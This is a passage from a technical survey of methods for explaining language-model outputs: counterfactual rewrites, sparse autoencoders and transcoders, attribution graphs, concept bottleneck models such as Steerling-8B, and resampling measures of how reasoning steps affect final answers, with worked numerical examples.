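where R is the reward and the original text has the attribute. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more words in the reviews that started with a vowel, estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those from two rewrites stayed close to it.

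The correction assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. It also works on average over many texts, so it suits a claim about a dataset better than an explanation of one answer. It doesn't help with missed pronouns. If "he" remains after both rewrites, the comparison still understates the effect of gender.

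"Everything else the same" can be ambiguous. If an applicant's gender changes, the work experience in her CV could stay the same or change to what she would probably have had as a man. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the second reading. They wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence each other, for example gender affecting education and experience. GPT-4o wrote texts of about 300 words from the resulting concept values, a template and an invented persona. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

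Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly ranked two concept changes by the size of their effect. Counterfactuals edited by a language model scored 0.49 on average, about the same as random guessing. Matching scored 0.74 when it used an encoder trained on the task. On *CEBaB*, edited counterfactuals had beaten matching. They suggest this is because the reference texts there are human edits, which language models imitate well.

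The benchmark's reference has a weakness too, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch and its wording can differ from the original in ways unrelated to the concept. Matching may also benefit because its candidate texts come from the same generator as the reference. Small edits therefore remain useful for testing whether an applicant's stated gender changed the model's answer, since only the gender should differ between the two texts. Testing how a model would treat men and women with typical careers requires letting the experience change as well.

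## Attributing a response to concepts inside the model

Changing a patient's age in the prompt can show that age affected the recommended treatment, but not what the model inferred from it. Explanations based on the model's internal concepts are meant to show such inferences, such as a link between age and heart disease. Researchers find patterns in the model's activations, label them, calculate how much each contributes to the output, and group related ones. Any of these steps can make the explanation less faithful.

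### Finding and labelling features

At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model seems to store more concepts than the vector has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁ to f_D, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from the rest:

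x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Each number fᵢ is the activation of one feature, and dᵢ is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt vector.

A transcoder has the same structure but learns to imitate an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation through the transcoder's features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each converts 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which at most 128 (about one in a thousand) can be active on any token.

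A person or a second language model labels each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active and looking at the output tokens it promotes. The label may fit only part of the feature's activity. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, and the 20 with the highest activation all concern multiplication, but many of the others are about a different topic. If the feature then contributes to an answer about that other topic, the label "multiplication" is misleading even when the calculated contribution is correct. Reading passages from the whole range of activations makes such a mismatch easier to spot.

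Critics also doubt that the features are units the model uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder learns only to rebuild activations, so its training doesn't ensure that the features match steps in the model's computation. The paper cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features. Random autoencoders also matched trained ones on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which develops a competing approach, but their objection is reasonable. Answering it requires changing a feature and measuring the effect on the output, preferably alongside the same change to a random feature.

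### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features into an attribution graph, a map of what a model computes on one prompt. The Anthropic team first built a replacement model that uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team then used the method to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Researchers from five organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

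For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on another, or on the logit of an output token, is then

direct effect = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", and the model answers "Sacramento". If a feature labelled "California" has an activation of 2.0 and its connection to the logit of "Sacramento" has a weight of 0.6, the feature adds 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 to that logit. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes these direct effects for every active feature and input token.

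A graph can contain thousands of features, and several may represent much the same idea. Analysts therefore merge related features by hand into larger nodes, called supernodes. The following invented features all affect the logit of "Sacramento":

| Feature label | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| Cities in California | 0.5 |
| Government of California | 0.9 |
| The American West Coast | 0.3 |
| The Gold Rush | −0.2 |

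A supernode made of the first two features has an effect of 1.4. Adding the West Coast feature raises this to 1.7, and then adding the Gold Rush feature lowers it to 1.5. All three sums are correct because the connections are linear while the attention weights stay fixed. Grouping features therefore avoids the interaction problem that makes sums of token scores unreliable. But the analyst's choice of groups still affects what the explanation appears to show. If all four features go into a node called "California", the reader can't see that one of them had a negative effect on the answer, or that most of the total effect came from a feature about government.

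Two projects try to make the grouping less dependent on one person's judgement. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline that gives the feature descriptions to a language model and has it form the groups. On 100 prompts about capitals, similar to the Oakland example, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step 97 times. Automated measures found its groups as interpretable as those made by people. However, the intermediate step in such prompts is known in advance, which is rarely true of a real response. A language model that groups features by their descriptions will also repeat any errors in those descriptions. The method in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* relies more on how the features behave. It measures how active each feature is on a set of extra prompts, classifies the features by their response patterns, and merges those with matching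 labels. It uses thresholds in place of the analyst's judgement, but somebody still has to choose them.

Researchers can test a group of features (a supernode), whoever formed it, by changing all its features at once. If switching off the "California" supernode makes the model stop answering "Sacramento", and replacing it with a "Texas" supernode produces "Austin", the group corresponds to something the model uses. Adding up the features' direct effects doesn't fully predict the result, because switching off one feature can also switch later ones on or off.

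### What the graph leaves unexplained

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. On the other half, an explanation based on the features alone would describe how the replacement model arrived at a different token.

The usual remedy is to add error nodes to the graph, each holding the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it. With these nodes, the graph accounts for the original model's output on that prompt, and the reader can see how much of the output came from errors. Most token methods give less information about what they leave out. But an error node has no label, and the graph doesn't show what produced it. Even a small error can matter if it contains the detail that decided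 between two answers.

Because analysts hold the attention weights fixed, the graph can show that information about Oakland reached the answer, but not why the model attended to "Oakland" instead of another city in the prompt. This omission is serious for questions about long documents, where much of the task is finding the right passage. Analysts also prune the graph to make it readable. Zhao and colleagues, for example, keep the nodes and connections that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output.

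### One graph for each reasoning step

Zhao and colleagues use attribution graphs to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds one graph per step and reduces it to a list of measurements, which a classifier uses to predict whether the step is wrong. The measurements include the number of active features, their activations and influence, the layers they come from, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the density of the connections. They also include the influence of the error nodes, so the classifier can take into account the unexplained part of the computation.

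Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the reasoning traces for Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only labels that matched a program's check. They also discarded everything after the first error, because a later step can be calculated correctly from a wrong number.

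The table compares the classifier with the best of ten other methods, which use output probabilities or the model's activations. The middle columns give the chance that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Incorrect steps | Best other method | CRV | Correct steps CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
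| Boolean | 0.2% | 59% | 76% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 63% | 70% | 80% |

CRV does better than the other methods on every task, although the comparison favours it somewhat because most of the others are not trained on these tasks. It would also produce many false alarms. In 10,000 arithmetic steps with 120 errors, catching 114 errors would also flag almost 3,700 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and think it requires too much computation for routine checking.

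The results only partly support the idea that wrong steps have a recognisable structure. On the arithmetic task, removing the measurements of how the nodes connect lowered the score from 92% to 91%, while removing the statistics on the features' activations and influence lowered it to 88%. The features' activations and influence therefore seem to matter more than the shape of the graph. Errors also look different from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 91% on arithmetic and 71% on GSM8K.

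A step's graph also covers less than the whole step, because Zhao and colleagues compute it at the step's last token. Earlier calculations appear only as far as they affect what the model predicts next. When they instead used the last token of the previous step, before the model had begun to write the current one, the score fell to 86% on arithmetic but did not change on GSM8K. On word problems, the classifier may therefore be recognising situations in which the model tends to fail, rather than errors in the step itself.

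Zhao and colleagues then used a graph to correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, and it answered 105 instead of 147. The graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue from that point, it added 7 to 14 and reached 147.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't confirm much about the model's reasoning. The wrong step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". A feature in the last layer affects the next word almost directly, so switching it off may have done little more than block "Multiply". Lin and colleagues had already corrected many answers by blocking a single token, without using internal features. Zhao and colleagues corrected one other error by strengthening a feature, and describe the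 experiments as a proof of concept.

### Models trained to predict through named concepts

Another approach is to choose the concepts first and train the model to use them. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020, predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then uses only those concepts to predict the output. A bird classifier might first estimate whether a bird has webbed feet and a long neck, then predict the species from those estimates alone. Generating text requires far more information than a list of named concepts can hold, so when Ismail and colleagues extended the idea to generative models in 2024, they added a channel for unnamed concepts.

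Madsen and colleagues applied this approach to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion model, which starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in gradually instead of writing strictly from left to right. They define its explanations as follows:

- A concept is a pair. One half is a variable that takes part in computing the output. The other is a card for human readers, with a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words.
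- Concept attribution divides the logit of an output token into a contribution from each concept and a remainder that belongs to none.
- An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of changes to the model's inputs or concepts, within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training has prepared it for changes of that kind.

The last condition addresses the problem of damaged text. Steerling-8B's training inputs contained masked tokens throughout, so an input with a masked word resembles the text it was trained on.

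The concepts enter the computation just before the model chooses a token. An ordinary transformer at this point has a vector h, and the logit of a token y is the product of h and a vector W_y that belongs to the token. Steerling-8B writes h as a sum:

h = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder)

Each concept has a fixed direction, which is multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. If a concept's activation is 0.8 and the product of its direction with W_y is 2.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit. If the unnamed concepts add 1.0 and the remainder adds 0.4, the logit is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.4.

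Madsen and colleagues stress that this decomposition is exact. It is exact because they define the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over, so any list of directions would add up to h with a large enough remainder. The training matters more than the exactness, because it pushes the model to keep the remainder small and to make the named concepts match labelled text.

The decomposition also explains only the final stage of the computation. An ordinary network still determines which concepts become active, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain that part. Even a large contribution may not affect which answer the model gives. The concept "California" could add 2.0 to the logits of both "Sacramento" and "Los Angeles", which would leave the choice between them unchanged. Explaining why the model wrote one and not the other requires looking at the difference between the two contributions.

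### Concepts over passages

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. A language model tagged 44 million passages, usually 150 to 256 tokens long, from 6.6 million documents. They clustered the 14 million distinct tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, including broad topics and tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text.

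These labels apply to passages, so the training data doesn't state which words express a concept. For each concept, the model produces an activation k at every token, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The calculation includes only the masked tokens. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to make the result high, so the main training data gives the model little guidance about where a concept belongs.

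Steerling-8B explains a passage of output by adding up each concept's contributions to all the tokens in the passage. This gives the reader one short list of concepts instead of a list for every token. But as with sums of token scores, a concept that contributes slightly to many tokens can outrank one that was decisive for a single token.

### How much of the output has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through the concepts. They add up the absolute contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder, then calculate the share from the first two. In the example above, this share is (2.0 + 1.0) / 3.4, or 0.88. The average for Steerling-8B after its main training was 0.876.

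The 88% share counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show that people can understand 88% of the output. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 2.9. Steerling-8B has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and for each token it can use up to 128 unnamed concepts but only 32 named ones. A separate figure for the named concepts would be more useful to someone reading an explanation.

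The claim that interpretability improves with scale also needs some caution. In smaller models, the share that passed through concepts rose with training compute. Extrapolating from these models predicted a share of 0.915 for Steerling-8B, somewhat higher than its actual share.

It is also uncertain whether the labels fit the concepts. Madsen and colleagues gave nine people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of the responses, people recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. For 34 concepts, people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The labelling pipeline therefore names word lists at least as well as people do.

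But this study tested the labels against text, not against the model's variables. For the variables, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A variable can also carry information that its card omits. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The score would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports.

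Steerling-8B's error in detecting concepts is hard to interpret. It averages 0.002 per concept, measured as cross-entropy, where 0 is perfect. But if a passage has about eight of the 33,732 labels, a model that assigned every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. The error is low mainly because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage.

### Changing the concepts and the cost of using them

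If the model really uses its concepts, strengthening one should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues tried this on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
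| Strengthening the concept, first version | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Strengthening the concept, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first version, strengthening a concept made it more prominent than naming it in the prompt did, but it also made the text worse. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such interventions in training. These concepts already had exact scores at the last stage, but that did not ensure that the model would respond when the researchers changed a concept in earlier layers.

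They then trained the model to activate a concept when someone inserts its direction, and to produce words associated with it. The improved result shows that this training worked and made the concepts more useful for control. It is weaker evidence for the explanations, since the model was trained to respond to exactly this intervention. A more demanding test would suppress a high-scoring concept in the earlier layers while the model writes a whole passage, then compare the resulting change with the concept's score.

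The loss in performance from using concepts is also uncertain. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model, averaged 61.8%. The gap between the two was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 8B averaged 54.7% on a different set of six benchmarks. These models differ in both training data and computation, so the gaps don't show how much the concepts reduce performance.

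Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computation by a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that the concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. This is plausible, because the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Comparing Steerling-8B with a version trained on the same data without the concept layer would measure the penalty directly at full size.

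## Measuring what a reasoning step does to the final answer

An attribution graph of a reasoning step explains what the model writes next. To find out how the step affects the final answer, researchers stop the reasoning trace just before the step and just after it, have the model finish from each point many times, and compare the answers. Because the model samples its tokens, each point yields a distribution of final answers. Researchers measure the change between the two distributions in four ways, which can rank two steps in opposite orders.

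The ticket problem from earlier, in which a 10% discount reduces a total of $50 to $45, can serve as an example. The model has already written that the total is 50, and it continues with two steps:

1. "Wait, there is a 10% discount."
2. "50 × 0.9 = 45."

All the figures for these steps are invented.

### Forcing an answer

The cheapest measure stops the trace and demands an answer. Bogdan and colleagues appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box after every sentence, and had the model complete the box 100 times. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the KL divergence between the answers before and after it:

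forced-answer importance = D( forced answers before the step ‖ forced answers after the step )

If the model has to answer before step 1, it outputs 45 in 10% of attempts and 50 in the rest. After step 1 it outputs 45 in 15%, because step 1 gives the discount but not the new price. After step 2 it outputs 45 in 95%. Step 1 therefore scores 0.01 nats and step 2 scores 2.13.

These scores correctly describe what the model can answer immediately, but they are a poor guide to what steered the trace. Step 1 is the reason the model did the calculation in step 2, and a forced answer gives the model no chance to act on a plan. If the solution depends on a calculation that the model always does late in the trace, all forced answers before that calculation will be wrong, and none of the earlier steps will appear to matter.

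### Resampling the rest of the trace

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. From each point, the model writes 100 rollouts, each continuing to a final answer. The resampling importance of a step is

resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) ),

where A′ is the final answer of a rollout that starts just before the step and A is that of a rollout that starts just after it. The point after one step is also the point before the next, so each set of rollouts serves two comparisons.

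Suppose 50% of the rollouts that start before step 1 end in 45, and 90% of those that start after it do. The importance of step 1 is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. After step 2, the share rises only to 94%, so step 2 scores 0.01 nats. The ranking of the two steps has reversed. Once the reasoning includes the discount, the model nearly always does the calculation, so 90% of the rollouts that start just before step 2 already end in 45.

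### Keeping only replacements with a different meaning

A rollout that starts before step 1 doesn't necessarily lack step 1. The model may write "But I forgot the discount" instead, and such a rollout shows little about what happens without the reminder. Counterfactual importance discards these rollouts:

counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ given that T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ),

where S is the original step and T is the step that the model writes in its place.

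Suppose 40 of the 100 rollouts that start before step 1 begin with the same reminder about the discount in other words, and 36 of these end in 45. Of the other 60, 14 end in 45. The measure compares this 23% with the 90% after step 1, which gives 1.25 nats. For step 2, suppose 90 of the 100 replacements do the same calculation, and five of the other ten end in 45. Comparing this 50% with the 94% after step 2 gives 0.74 nats.

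Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different in meaning if their cosine similarity, measured with the sentence encoder MiniLM, is below 0.8. This is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of the replacements in their data necessarily count as different. The filter also checks only the sentence written in place of the original. *Thought Branches* points out that the model can express the same idea later in the rollout, and the rollout still counts as one without the step.

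### Advantage

The three measures so far use KL divergence, which is never negative, so they can't distinguish a helpful step from a harmful one. Suppose the model had instead written "The discount is only for children" as step 1, and the chance of 45 had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The resampling importance would be 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), which is again 0.51 nats.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, propose a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

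A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of a chosen outcome when the model continues from s, the trace so far. Q(s, a) is the probability of the same outcome after the model has added step a. The estimate of each probability is the share of rollouts that end in that outcome. The advantage of a step is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the reminder and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for the remark about children.

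The outcome can be a correct answer or the answer the original trace gave, right or wrong. Du and colleagues call the advantage for the second outcome self-advantage. If the original trace ended in 50, the reminder would have a positive advantage for correctness but a negative self-advantage.

Naming an outcome also keeps irrelevant changes out of the score. Suppose a step leaves the probability of the correct answer at 0.5 but lowers one wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, nearly as large as for the reminder, but the advantage for correctness is zero. KL divergence also gives more weight to changes near certainty. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats and a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 gives 0.17, although both are advantages of 0.1.

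Finally, advantages add up along the trace. The two steps have advantages of +0.40 and +0.04, which sum to the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.94. KL scores don't add up this way. However, advantage tracks only one outcome, so it doesn't show a change from one wrong answer to another unless one of them is the chosen outcome.

| Measure | "Wait, there is a 10% discount" | "50 × 0.9 = 45" |
|---|---|---|
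| Forced-answer importance | 0.01 | 2.13 |
| Resampling importance | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual importance | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Advantage for the answer 45 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

### Necessary steps that the model always writes

The calculation in the example is necessary in the ordinary sense, since nobody can get from 50 to 45 without it, yet its advantage is close to zero. Let r be the share of replacements that mean the same as the original step, and assume that these do as well as the original. Then

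advantage = (1 − r) × (success with the step − success with a different step).

The calculation's advantage is 0.1 × (0.94 − 0.50), or about 0.04. If the model wrote the same calculation every time, r would be 1 and the advantage would be zero, even if the trace would have gone badly without it. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that is evaluating a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in the trace. None of the intermediate results has any advantage, although each is required. They don't regard this as a flaw, because an observer learns nothing new from such a step about where the trace is heading.

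Their defence is sound as long as readers know what the score measures. Advantage helps explain why a trace succeeded when others by the same model failed. It is the wrong measure for deciding which steps could be cut from a trace, since the answer may depend on a step with no advantage.

Counterfactual importance is meant to capture such steps, but the estimate rests on little data when the model rarely writes anything else in their place. The calculation's score of 0.74 nats came from ten rollouts, five of which ended in 45. If seven had ended in 45, the score would be 0.28, and if three had, it would be 1.38. Differences this large often arise by chance with ten rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements, and Du and colleagues make the same objection.

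Noise raises a KL score on average. If a step has no effect and two answers are equally likely, comparing two sets of 100 rollouts gives a score of about 0.01 nats on average, and comparing 10 rollouts with 100 gives about 0.06. Predictable steps therefore tend to look slightly more important than they are. By contrast, errors in the advantage of a single step chosen in advance are as likely to be positive as negative.

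### Planning and calculation in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues applied the first three measures to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they generated one correct and one incorrect trace, giving the 20 traces described earlier. They drew 100 rollouts at every sentence and analysed only the sentences before the model settled on an answer, that is, before more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

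Active computation was the most important category of sentence when measured by forced answers. Plan generation and uncertainty management scored well above both active computation and fact retrieval on counterfactual importance. Among the rarer categories, problem setup scored fairly high, self-checking scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results on the same ten problems.

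The ticket example shows how both rankings can be right. A calculation produces a number that the model can copy when forced to answer, but an earlier decision has often made the calculation predictable by the time the model starts it. A plan contains no number to copy, but it determines which calculations the rollouts will contain.

In one trace, for example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of correct rollouts declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Forced answers didn't reveal the role of this sentence, because the conversion didn't produce a result until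 much later.

Calculations may rank low partly because of the filter, though. Bogdan and colleagues found that replacements for active computation differed from the original less often than replacements for plans or expressions of doubt. Part of this difference is real, since there are few ways to multiply 50 by 0.9. But a sentence encoder can also give "50 × 0.9 = 45" and "50 × 0.9 = 40" a high similarity, because they share nearly all their characters. The filter would then discard the rollouts with the wrong product, which are needed to measure how much the right product affects the final answer. Comparing the numbers in the two sentences as well as their vectors would remove this doubt.

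By its formula, resampling importance should underestimate steps that the model keeps rewriting in similar words, although Bogdan and colleagues say it may overestimate them. When a rollout that starts before the step produces it again, it ends in much the same answers as rollouts that start after the step. This makes the two answer distributions more alike and lowers the score, as happened for both steps in the ticket example.

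The choice of problems also limits the findings. On a problem that the model always solves, every rollout would end in the same answer and every sentence would score zero. The ranking therefore describes problems that the model solves only some of the time, and it is based on only ten of them.

### How the chance of success moves along a trace

A team at Apple looked at whole traces instead of categories of sentences. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there:

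potential(s) = P( correct answer given the trace so far, s )

The potential at a point in the trace is V(s) with a correct answer as the outcome, so the rise in potential over a stretch is that stretch's advantage. The estimate at each point uses 128 rollouts.

For their main statistics, they used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for school students. They had each of six models write 128 traces per problem, kept only the correct ones, and left out problems that a model always solved. They then divided each trace into 20 chunks and looked for four patterns in the potential:

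- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points over one chunk, not counting the end of the trace.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, over any number of chunks.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point, although the trace ended in the correct answer.
- A trace is monotonic if the potential never falls by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

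| Model | Reasoning model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Even in traces that ended correctly, progress was rarely steady. Between 36% and 62% of them contained a single chunk that raised the chance of success by 40 points or more, which suggests that much of the difficulty was concentrated in a few steps. Such jumps were less common on the easier MATH-500 set, at 19% to 30%, where the chance of success has less room to rise.

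The table doesn't support Bachmann and colleagues' further conclusion that reasoning models go on more tangents and progress more erratically than other models. Qwen3-32B had fewer tangents and more monotonic traces than either Llama model, and the differences between model families are as large as those between reasoning and other models. The chunks also differ in length. One twentieth of a 20,000-token reasoning trace is 1,000 tokens, enough to contain several steps, while one twentieth of a short solution may be a sentence or two.

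When Bachmann and colleagues read the traces alongside the curves, some of the rises made sense. On a geometry problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B's potential dropped when the model tried a standard inequality that was too weak. It recovered when the model noticed that two of the sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that the model tends to get wrong, even though it had reliably done harder arithmetic just before. In another trace, a model set up a system of equations and solved for the first unknown with little gain in potential. Most of the gain came from substituting that value to get the second unknown, which a person would find easy. The researchers call such rises "reasoning jumps". These jumps show that the potential measures what is difficult for a particular model, which can differ from what a mathematician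 would call the key step.

They attribute most late spikes in potential to guessing. For example, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length about one problem without any rise in potential, then answered 80, which was correct but didn't follow from anything it had written. But the statistic can't distinguish a guess from a difficult last calculation that the model usually gets wrong, so someone still has to read the flagged traces.

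Keeping only correct traces also affects the curves, because this selection alone guarantees that the average potential can't fall. Bachmann and colleagues prove this result and take it to reflect the accumulation of evidence, but it would also hold for a game of pure chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success and then takes one of two equally likely steps. One raises the chance to 90% and the other lowers it to 10%. Nine in ten of the successful traces took the first step, so their average potential rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Over all traces, the average is still 0.50.

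In a second experiment, a weaker model finished traces that a stronger model had begun. Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when it started from part of a trace by Qwen3-32B or by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer. As little as 20% of the trace was enough for a significant improvement, including on problems the weaker model hadn't solved before. This suggests that some of the benefit of a good trace is in its text, which other models can use. The experiment doesn't show which step helped, because the first fifth of a trace can contain a useful restatement of the problem, a choice of method and several results.

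### How often a single step matters

Du and colleagues counted consequential steps, which they define as steps whose self-advantage has at least a 95% probability of being above 0.1 or below −0.1. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets and generated ten traces per problem with three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, plus a smaller collection with it on. They treated each paragraph as a step and sampled 50 rollouts at each one.

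Consequential steps are rare. In one test set, they made up only 1.8% of the steps by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the share was even lower with thinking mode on. Nearly every response to the AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems often had none.

The ranking of step types agrees only partly with the one in *Thought Anchors*. In correct answers by Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode, uncertainty management and self-checking were most often consequential. With thinking mode on, active computation and uncertainty management ranked highest, and planning did not stand out. In incorrect answers, the statement of the final answer ranked highest in both modes, which suggests that the model often produced a wrong answer at the very end. The two studies use different models, unit sizes and measures, so it is hard to tell which difference explains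 the disagreement. Uncertainty management was important in both, so that finding is more secure.

Du and colleagues also report that larger models and thinking mode do better mainly because more of their responses have a high chance of success from the first step. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% when Qwen3-1.7B used thinking mode. They infer that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but the measure doesn't establish this. Every rollout from the first step includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance of success there means that the model reliably solves the problem by reasoning, not that it already has the answer. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would test the claim directly.

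### Cost and precision

Scoring all 144 sentences of an average trace in *Thought Anchors* takes 14,400 rollouts. A rollout from the beginning is about as long as the whole trace and one from the end is very short, so the average is about half a trace, or 2,100 tokens. Explaining one trace of 4,208 tokens therefore takes about 30 million tokens, and explaining all 20 takes around 600 million. Forced answers need only about 144,000 tokens per trace if each answer is ten tokens long, although the model also has to read the trace up to every stopping point.

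Bachmann and colleagues give the general formula:

tokens ≈ rollouts per point × number of points × length of the trace / 2

If the points stay equally far apart, the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many points and rollouts twice as long. The easiest way to reduce this number is to measure at fewer points. With 128 rollouts at each of 20 points, the same 4,208-token trace requires about 5.4 million tokens, but each score then covers about seven sentences. Du and colleagues had to leave out thinking-mode responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total.

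Even 100 rollouts give only a rough estimate of a single step's effect. When the chance of an outcome is near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 rollouts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the 95% level. With 50 rollouts per set, the margin is about 20 points, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Over 144 sentences, a test at the 5% level would flag about seven that have no effect. Neighbouring steps also share a set of rollouts, so an error in that set affects both estimates. If 60 of 100 rollouts succeed where 50 should have, the step before them appears to add 10 points and the step after them appears to subtract 10.

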